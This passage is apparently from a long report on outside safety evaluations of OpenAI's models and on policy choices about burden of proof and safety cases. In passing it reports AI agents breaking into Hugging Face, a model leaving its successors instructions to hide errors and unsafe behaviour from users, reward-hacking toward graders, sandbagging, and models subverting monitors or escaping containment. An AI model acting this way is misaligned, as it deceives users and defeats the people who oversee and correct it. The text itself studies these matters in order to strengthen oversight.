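| Publication | Two public reports | OpenAI says assessors may publish findings | A public report on released models only; the full version goes to a board committee | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

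The agreements improve on the summer's arrangements. Six people working for four months is about 500 working days, compared with at most 18 for the three researchers who investigated the break-in. METR can also choose its own priorities within the training run, and Transluce can read the models' unedited reasoning.

But Transluce said its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about all four agreements in an NPR story carried by HeadTopics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She objected that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Slack matters because an engineer may mention a strange result there long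 before anyone puts it in a formal report, if anyone ever does.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Its protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help protect its trade secrets and make broader access easier to justify later.

A more important gap is that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, as Mowshowitz points out. A model could do well in all four assessments even if OpenAI had skipped a safety review it had promised. OpenAI also acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment and was given a narrower assignment.

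Goodfire's assignment looks more like consulting than assessment. The main readers of its findings will be OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve safety. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but Goodfire's conclusions about OpenAI deserve less weight than those of an evaluator with no such ties.

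### Redactions and attestations

Apollo and Transluce can tell readers whether OpenAI's redactions affected their conclusions, which METR and Redwood could not do in their summer review of the monitoring system. This is a large improvement because a reader who knows that the evidence for a conclusion is missing can treat that conclusion with more caution, even without knowing what the evidence was.

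Transluce will study at least one internal-only model but cannot publish any results about it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on experimental models. If Transluce found signs of similar behaviour in an internal-only model, it could tell the board committee but not the public. OpenAI may fear that the results would reveal its unreleased products to competitors. Delaying publication for a fixed period, or until the model's release, would protect much of that secrecy without permanently withholding the findings.

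OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest others. If an employee OpenAI has not chosen approaches Apollo's evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage anonymous tips, which are sometimes the only way an outsider learns where to look.

Apollo can publish what it hears in an approved conversation only if it establishes the fact independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement called an attestation. If OpenAI declines to provide one, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

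Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a weekend while staff were using a new model. If Apollo can see the system's logs and finds a gap, it has confirmed the claim independently. Without access to the logs, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses, readers will learn that it declined to confirm something relevant, but probably not that a monitor was off.

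There is a reasonable case for attestation, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator could misunderstand a casual remark. A formal statement also puts OpenAI on record, which would make it harder for the company to dismiss the fact later as one engineer's opinion. But requiring attestation lets the company under assessment block testimony that nobody can confirm elsewhere. In court, an engineer could testify under oath without the employer's endorsement.

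The veto matters less when the evaluators have broad access to records, because they can confirm most of what they hear and need OpenAI's agreement much less often. Apollo could help readers judge the veto's effect by publishing how many attestations it requested and how many OpenAI declined. Two refusals out of forty might reflect ordinary caution about trade secrets, while twenty would suggest OpenAI was protecting itself from unwelcome findings.

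### Who settles a disagreement

Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree about access, a redaction or another condition, Transluce first goes to its contact at OpenAI. It can then take the dispute to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also raise concerns with the committee directly.

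Transluce describes the committee as independent. The committee will receive the unredacted findings, so it can compare them with the public version and ask why a passage is missing. Its members also face less daily pressure to launch products than the executives do. This arrangement could work well for a dispute about whether a paragraph contains a trade secret.

But the committee belongs to the organisation that controls OpenAI, so it is not neutral. An evaluator who believed the board itself had overlooked a danger would be appealing to the people they were criticising. Kalkar and colleagues' proposal for an outside arbitrator with binding powers would avoid this problem, but it would require legislation or at least a contract OpenAI was willing to sign.

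Transluce has editorial control, so it can publish its conclusions without first settling any disagreement with OpenAI, and OpenAI can publish a reply. OpenAI's executives would still decide whether to act on those conclusions.

### The dispute over Apollo's access

The arrangement was in dispute within three weeks. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was treating the "full scope" of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) gives the English wording. According to EconoTimes, Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

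Nightingale supported Apollo in a memo that TechCrunch reported and Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) summarises. Nightingale called Apollo's access insufficient for its assessment and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. He said evaluators had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence decisions during the talks. Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026) reports that another OpenAI employee described the disputed part as the complete training run of a frontier model.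 If so, "one part" could mean a great deal of material, but Chen's description is a better guide because this account is brief and second-hand.

Chen was referring to a run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. This is a sensible place to start because Apollo's earlier research with OpenAI had shown that models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what users ask for as this stage proceeds. OpenAI had also found that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving its future versions instructions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

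Whether one run is enough depends on what Apollo is supposed to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make confidently to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods developers use to align and control it or its successors. The pilot uses essentially the same four claims.

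| Claim | What one training run could show | What Apollo would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Whether the rewards in this run encouraged it | Other stages of training, and other models |
| Strong tests do not elicit subversion | How versions of this model respond to Apollo's tests | Tests of the other models that staff use |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Almost nothing | Records of what models did while working for staff |
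| Monitors would detect the reasoning behind subversion | Whether they detect it in this run | Evidence from other models and from everyday use |

A single attempt would refute the claim about internal use, but Apollo would have to search the records of all internal use to confirm it, and a training run does not contain those records. If Meinke has described the scope correctly, Nightingale's prediction is right for at least this claim.

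However, Apollo and OpenAI had agreed to assess the claims in two stages, and Chen spoke of *initial* access. He may have meant that Apollo would start with one run and receive more for the later stage. Meinke's phrase "full scope" suggests that OpenAI had told Apollo otherwise. Neither organization has published a document that would show who is right.

OpenAI's November announcement gives Apollo some support. OpenAI named its largest reinforcement learning run as the subject of METR's assessment. For Apollo's first stage, it promised access to selected public and unreleased models, along with training data, evaluation results and records of training interventions. Access to one run of one model would be less than that. But the terms also restricted Apollo to agreed claims, specific models and specific periods, so the parties may have left the choice of models for later.

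Chen's complaint about Apollo going public is harder to accept. OpenAI had agreed that Apollo could publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a right Apollo considered essential to the pilot. Meinke may have used that right earlier than OpenAI expected. But an evaluator who can't compel access has little leverage apart from publicity, and a public warning before the work is finished gives the company time to fix the problem.

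Infobae reported that, as of 5 December, neither side had identified a specific request that OpenAI had refused. OpenAI had not said which part of Meinke's statement was wrong. METR, Goodfire and Transluce either declined to comment to TechCrunch or did not respond, and Apollo's final report had no date. On this evidence, OpenAI seems to be giving Apollo less than Altman promised in September. It is unclear whether OpenAI is also giving Apollo less than they agreed in November.

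Publishing a list of evaluators' requests to OpenAI would resolve much of the dispute without revealing secrets. The list could give the date of each request, the claim it concerned, and OpenAI's answer and reasons. Transluce has said it will report what it requested and what OpenAI approved or declined. If Apollo published an entry such as "records of internal use, requested for the third claim, declined on security grounds", readers would know exactly what the two sides disagreed about.

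### Weighing evidence that readers cannot see

When Anthropic published a report in 2025 on the risk of sabotage by its models, it let METR read the passages removed from the public version, and METR commented on the redactions in its own review. Readers still had to trust METR, but they no longer had to rely on Anthropic alone. By contrast, METR could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted from the summary of the 2026 monitoring review.

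Anthropic has continued to redact important evidence, including METR's later analysis of what might slow the acceleration of AI research. METR warned readers about that gap, but they could not learn from the warning which conclusion the missing analysis supported. To judge Amodei's pledge properly, outsiders will need to compare the terms Anthropic gives embedded evaluators with the access its own researchers have.

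Evaluators could make redactions more informative by labelling each one with its length, the reason for it and its effect on the conclusion. A label might read: "Two paragraphs removed for security. They explain how to disable a monitor, and our rating of that monitor depends on them." This would tell a legislator which rating to question without helping an attacker much. It would also be riskier for the company to give a false reason, because the evaluator has seen the text and could object.

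An evaluator who hopes to be invited back may hesitate to object to redactions, so it would help to have a second reviewer with permission to see the full text. The reviewer would check whether each redaction had a proper reason and whether the public version gave a fair impression of the whole. One person could read a 61-page report in a day or two, much less work than the evaluation itself. Britain's AISI would be a good candidate, since it already tests unreleased models and doesn't depend on developers for income. OpenAI's board committee could do part of the job, but readers who distrust OpenAI would be less likely to believe it.

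A second reviewer cannot make up for records that the first evaluator never saw. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has attempted subversion somewhere inside OpenAI, and that Apollo would recognise the evidence 80% of the time if it had the right records. If Apollo searched all the records and found nothing, the reader's estimate should fall to about 8%. If Apollo saw only a quarter of the records, and the evidence was equally likely to be in any of them, the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The two reports might be worded almost identically, so evaluators need to describe their access as carefully as their findings.

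Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret. If a developer learns them, it may train its model on them, even by accident, and the model will then look safer than it is. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluations of proprietary AI systems, argues that both sides need privacy and explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to provide it. At OpenAI, Apollo's team has to work on the company's computers. This protects OpenAI's secrets but may make it hard for Apollo to hide its tests from the company.

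If Nightingale's prediction is right, Apollo will neither confirm nor refute some of the claims OpenAI needs to make about its models. A verdict of "we could not tell" would be more useful than a confident one based on a single training run. OpenAI would still have to decide whether to keep using the models in the meantime.

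## How to decide while experts still disagree

Developers and governments often have to act before experts agree about a risk. Waiting for agreement is harder to defend if more discussion and evidence often don't produce it, as one unusually sustained attempt to bring together people who disagree about AI risk suggests.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) defines such a catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

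Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, and the other two were experts in relevant fields. The eleven concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, had recommended some of them. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

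The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The arguments may not have caused all of this change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the remaining gap.

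The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, near-term questions whose answers ought to change people's minds. For the most promising ones, the researchers calculated how much the answer would narrow the gap on average, weighting each possible answer by how likely the participants thought it was. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of about 5%.

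Much of the disagreement came from assumptions that results by 2030 were unlikely to overturn. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often driven less intelligent species to extinction. The groups were much closer on the distant future. The median sceptic put the risk of AI causing a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a large fall in population or well-being, at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%.

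The study was small, and the organisers had chosen participants because they disagreed. But scholars who work with their opponents on other subjects don't often report a clear change of mind either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said somebody's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer.

### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

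Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and end up disagreeing more than before. Suppose a test result is ten times as likely if the world is heading for an AI catastrophe as it is if the world is not. Under the rules of probability, someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% should raise it to about 1%, and someone who put it at 25% should raise it to about 77%. The gap between them grows from about 25 percentage points to about 76.

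The mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they start from identical assumptions and each knows the other's estimate. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* identifies identical starting assumptions as the doubtful requirement. The sceptics and the concerned group plainly didn't meet it.

Past accuracy gives a government little reason to prefer either superforecasters' or subject experts' forecasts for 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked predictions that 169 people made in 2022 on 38 questions that were settled by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall, and both underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to doubt anyone who is sure that AI will advance slowly.

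Newer surveys suggest that experts and superforecasters disagree less about less extreme harms. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the median superforecaster 70%, according to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI advances slowly until 2030 and 10% if it advances rapidly.

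Experts and superforecasters also gave similar dates for AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports medians of 2050 and 2047, assuming AGI arrives this century. These surveys used a different panel and different questions from the 2023 project, so they do not show that its two camps now agree. Opinions can also vary widely around a median.

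People who disagree about a probability may still want the same policy. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought governments should respond the same way to a 1% and a 25% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity, because "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" of being far too high. If that is right, a government doesn't need to know which camp is right before it acts.

### Sarewitz's warning about more research

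The science-policy scholar Daniel Sarewitz gave a more pessimistic account in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004). He argued that nature is so complicated that every side of a political dispute can find sound facts to support its position. An ecologist and a plant geneticist may study the same genetically modified crop and have different worries about it, because researchers in their fields ask different questions. More research then gives each side more evidence to use against the other. At Yucca Mountain, the proposed nuclear waste site, years of study had made estimates of how water moves through the rock less certain. Sarewitz wanted people to argue openly about their values and settle on goals through politics, then use science to pursue those goals.

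AI evaluations already give opposing sides accurate figures to cite. A company can accurately say that METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11 hours, and a campaigner can cite METR's measurement of over 270 hours just as accurately.

Evidence can sometimes end a dispute, even when a lot of money depends on the answer. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and aircraft measurements two years later tied it to chlorine from industrial chemicals. In 1988 DuPont, the largest manufacturer of those chemicals, promised to stop making them. The prospect of substitutes made this easier, but DuPont probably would not have made the promise without the evidence.

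Values may also matter less in the dispute about AI catastrophe than in Sarewitz's examples. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper about debates on the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, notes that people still disagree even though they share an interest in making AI beneficial and avoiding catastrophe. In the 2023 project, sceptics who distrusted theoretical arguments said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates. Sarewitz's warning therefore applies best to acceptability claims, because no demonstration can settle how much risk people should tolerate. It is less persuasive for claims about whether a model can escape from a test environment.

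### Burden and standard of proof

Courts have to reach a verdict even when the evidence is inconclusive, and they use two rules to do it. The burden of proof determines which side loses if the evidence does not settle the matter, and the standard of proof determines how strong the evidence must be. In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. Some cases require "clear and convincing" evidence, and a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

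Suppose that after testing a model, everyone agrees there is a 30% chance it is too dangerous to release and a 70% chance it is safe. The table shows the outcome under different rules. Courts rarely attach numbers to their standards, so the percentages are only illustrations.

| Standard of proof | Critics must prove danger | Developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (over 20%) | Hold the model back | Release |
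| More likely than not (over 50%) | Release | Release |
| Clear and convincing (over 75%) | Release | Hold the model back |

At the 75% standard, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden of proof loses. The choice of standard also affects the outcome, since a developer with the burden would win at 50% but lose at 75%. One way to set the standard is to derive it from the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed danger.

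In practice, people rarely agree on a figure such as 30%, and the burden of proof then matters even more because it gives one side a reason to produce evidence. If critics must prove danger, a developer can win by keeping its records closed, but if the developer must prove safety, it loses by doing so. If Apollo reported that it could not reach a conclusion, OpenAI could continue under the first rule but would have to stop under the second.

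In one part of its research, OpenAI already puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. When an alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). A strict rule is easy to adopt here because a mistaken pause wastes only some computing time.

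### Three rules for acting under uncertainty

A government could wait for demonstrated harm before it restricts a model. The policy analyst Adam Thierer defended something close to this in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), where he argued that companies should be free to experiment unless someone makes a compelling case that a technology will cause serious harm. Many feared harms never happen, and a government that regulates them in advance may block useful products without preventing any harm. When this rule fails, it is usually because the government acts too late. The rule would justify tighter controls on test environments now that agents have broken into Hugging Face, but it would offer no protection against an engineered virus if the first demonstrated harm were an epidemic.

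A government could instead make the developer show that a model is safe, as American law has required of drug companies since 1938. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide because the company's evidence was inadequate. She did not have to prove that the drug was harmful. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed its sale. The typical error under this rule is keeping good products from people who need them. In the 1970s, critics of the agency complained of a "drug lag" because some medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States.

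Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the security researcher Sean Heelan applying this rule to AI training. Heelan thinks a company should train its models only if it can guarantee that they won't interfere with other people's systems, and that the difficulty of doing so is the company's problem. Mowshowitz would tolerate some damage if the company could and did pay for it, but not the risk of unlimited damage. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, went further and asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until outsiders had approved its safeguards.

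The remaining option is to agree beforehand on triggers for stricter safeguards. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, METR introduced the idea of frontier safety policies built around dangerous capabilities in 2023. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are examples of such triggers. Triggers suit people who disagree about the future because neither side has to change the other's estimate for 2100. A sceptic who expects no model to cross a threshold loses little by promising strict safeguards if one does, and a worried opponent gets the safeguards in the situation she fears.

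Triggers typically fail by missing a danger that nobody listed or nobody could measure. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for risks that meet five criteria, including that they are measurable. It puts several worrying abilities into "research categories" without thresholds, including deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards. A model could improve a great deal at either without activating a trigger. Developers can also move a threshold as their models approach it, which is a reason to have someone else set the thresholds.

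A trigger for safeguards also needs a burden of proof. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. That finding would activate safeguards if they are required unless a model is shown to lack the ability, but not if they require proof that the model has it. OpenAI took the cautious reading and extended its stricter monitoring to all uses of Astra that involved tools. Legislators who set thresholds in law should specify which reading applies, because early test results will often be ambiguous.

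### How a safety case shifts the burden

OpenAI had also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold that month until it had, among other things, "more evidence of alignment". It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. OpenAI had the burden of proof but also decided when it had met that burden.

A more formal way to do this is to write a safety case. Anthropic thinks a safety case should be clear and checkable, and should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of a catastrophe. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that a training run can continue without the model reaching outside computers. It then breaks this into smaller claims about how well the test environment contains the model and how reliably monitors would notice an escape attempt, and supplies evidence for each.

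A critic of a safety case only has to show that part of its argument fails, not that the model is dangerous. For example, if the developer's attack team checked the test environment with last month's model, the developer has to explain why the result still holds for this month's stronger model. Without a safety case, the critic would have to find an escape route herself, probably without access to the system.

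In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, because new kinds of behaviour emerge as models become more capable.

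Under the proposal, the documentation would cover the model's alignment, its containment and the monitoring of its actions. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese account of the guidelines, somebody outside the training team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If somebody later finds a flaw that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security hole, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

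Single vetoes make a run easier to stop than a majority vote would, and the dissent report gives somebody the job of disagreeing. Mowshowitz thought the list would be a large improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. But he doubted it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced model, partly because a list of known risks gives little information about unknown ones. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also criticises AI safety cases from the standpoint of safety assurance, the discipline that developed safety cases in safety-critical industries.

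A safety case can go wrong, as one did in military aviation. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. In his 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He found that the contractor that was supposed to give independent advice had not done its job properly. He also found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. An AI developer with a good record and a launch date could easily make the same mistake.

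### Who should judge the safety case

Everyone with a veto in OpenAI's proposal works for OpenAI. The board's Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety case, and auditors would get enough access to check it, but neither is listed among those who can stop a run. In November OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, which leaves open how often it will do so. Mowshowitz would give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that approval does not depend on one level of management.

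More internal vetoes would help with a careless team but not with a pressure that everyone in the company feels. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) uses "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk. Whoever approves a safety case therefore also decides which risks other people should accept, and a company's staff have no special authority to decide that.

Britain's offshore oil industry has a better arrangement. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government required operators to write a safety case for each installation and to get the regulator's acceptance before operating it. The operator writes the safety case because it knows the platform best, and a public official decides whether the case is good enough.

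For AI, the developer could write the safety case, outside evaluators could write the dissent report, and a regulator could accept or reject the result. *Safety Cases*, by Hilton, Buhl and colleagues and published by AISI, argues that safety cases can help demonstrate safety to decision-makers. That is easier if the decision-maker did not write the case. A regulator could not read hundreds of pages before every small experiment, so it could reserve its approval for the largest runs and for models near a Critical threshold, and leave the rest to the company's own reviewers.

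### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, described an "evidence dilemma". If governments act early on weak evidence, their measures may be ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, society may be unprepared for the harm and it may be too late to prevent it.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should write rules that also produce evidence. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. They recommend that companies publish more about their safety practices and tests, that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers, and that governments collect reports of harm after release. Each measure would be useful whether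 or not AI turns out to be very dangerous, which makes it easier for people who disagree about the risks to support. Bommasani and a partly different group made a similar case in *Science* in July 2025.

Bommasani and colleagues count simulations, adversarial testing and the history of other industries as evidence, and do not insist on waiting for harm. They accept these sources partly because AI evaluation is too immature to supply anything like medicine's randomised trials.

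In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and two colleagues agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but argued that requiring a very high standard of evidence for regulation leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. New or hard-to-measure harms leave less evidence than familiar ones, and companies choose much of what they disclose. Casper and his colleagues also pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s had called for more evidence to delay regulation. They concluded that a government that wants evidence-based policy should first make rules that help people find the evidence, and listed 15 goals for such rules.

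The two groups therefore recommend much the same first step. They differ mainly in what worries them. Casper and his colleagues fear that the demand for evidence will become an excuse for inaction. The history they cite is a good reason to ask who benefits from a delay, but it cannot show that a particular request for evidence is insincere. The trial of novices in a virology laboratory found much smaller effects than experts had predicted, so a law based on those predictions would have rested on a mistake.

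One way to decide while experts disagree is to require stronger evidence for more burdensome measures. A rule that makes developers report serious incidents burdens them little and is easy to repeal, so a reasonable suspicion of danger should be enough to justify it. An order to withdraw a popular model needs much better evidence. The EU's AI Act already works roughly like this, since suspicion is enough for an alert but not for a restriction. If the harm would be irreversible, however, a government might reasonably order a short pause on weak evidence, provided that the order expires unless the evidence improves.

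Rules that generate evidence do not fully resolve the dilemma, because somebody still has to decide what to do while the reports come in. The 2023 forecasting project also suggests that the two camps may remain nearly as far apart after several more years of results.

### Who should set the burden

Outside evaluators seem like natural candidates to set the burden of proof because they know what tests can establish, and a legislature should certainly consult them if it sets the burden itself. It could ban a model, perhaps unintentionally, by requiring a level of proof that no existing test can provide, or regulate nothing by setting a standard that every model can meet.

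The burden of proof determines who is harmed when the evidence is inconclusive. If critics must prove that a system is dangerous, the public suffers from undetected dangers, whereas if developers must prove that it is safe, they and their customers suffer from false alarms. Skill at testing models doesn't give anyone the right to decide who bears these losses. Evaluators also have an interest in the decision, because a law requiring developers to prove safety would create a lot of work for evaluators, though developers have a larger interest in making critics prove danger.

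An elected legislature is best placed to choose, because the people who bear the losses can vote its members out. It could ask a mini-public how much risk people will tolerate and have a regulator turn the answer into thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that governments be able to update those thresholds and replace the measures behind them, which a regulator can do faster than a legislature. The legislature should still set some rules itself, such as requiring developers to prove a model is safe if it could help cause mass deaths.

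Even people who think such deaths are unlikely have a good reason to make that choice. The developer has the records, the model and the engineers, so it can usually produce the evidence more cheaply than anyone else. This reason is weaker for small companies and minor harms, where proving safety could cost more than it is worth.

OpenAI has accepted part of this in principle. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, asked on the company's behalf for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes the company as saying that whether to pursue fully autonomous self-improvement must depend partly on "informed democratic choices". But a company that helps write the rules may press for a standard it can easily meet.

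Legislators who do nothing also choose a burden of proof. Without a law to the contrary, a developer can train and release a model unless somebody proves there is reason to stop it, so the burden falls on the people with the least access to the evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.
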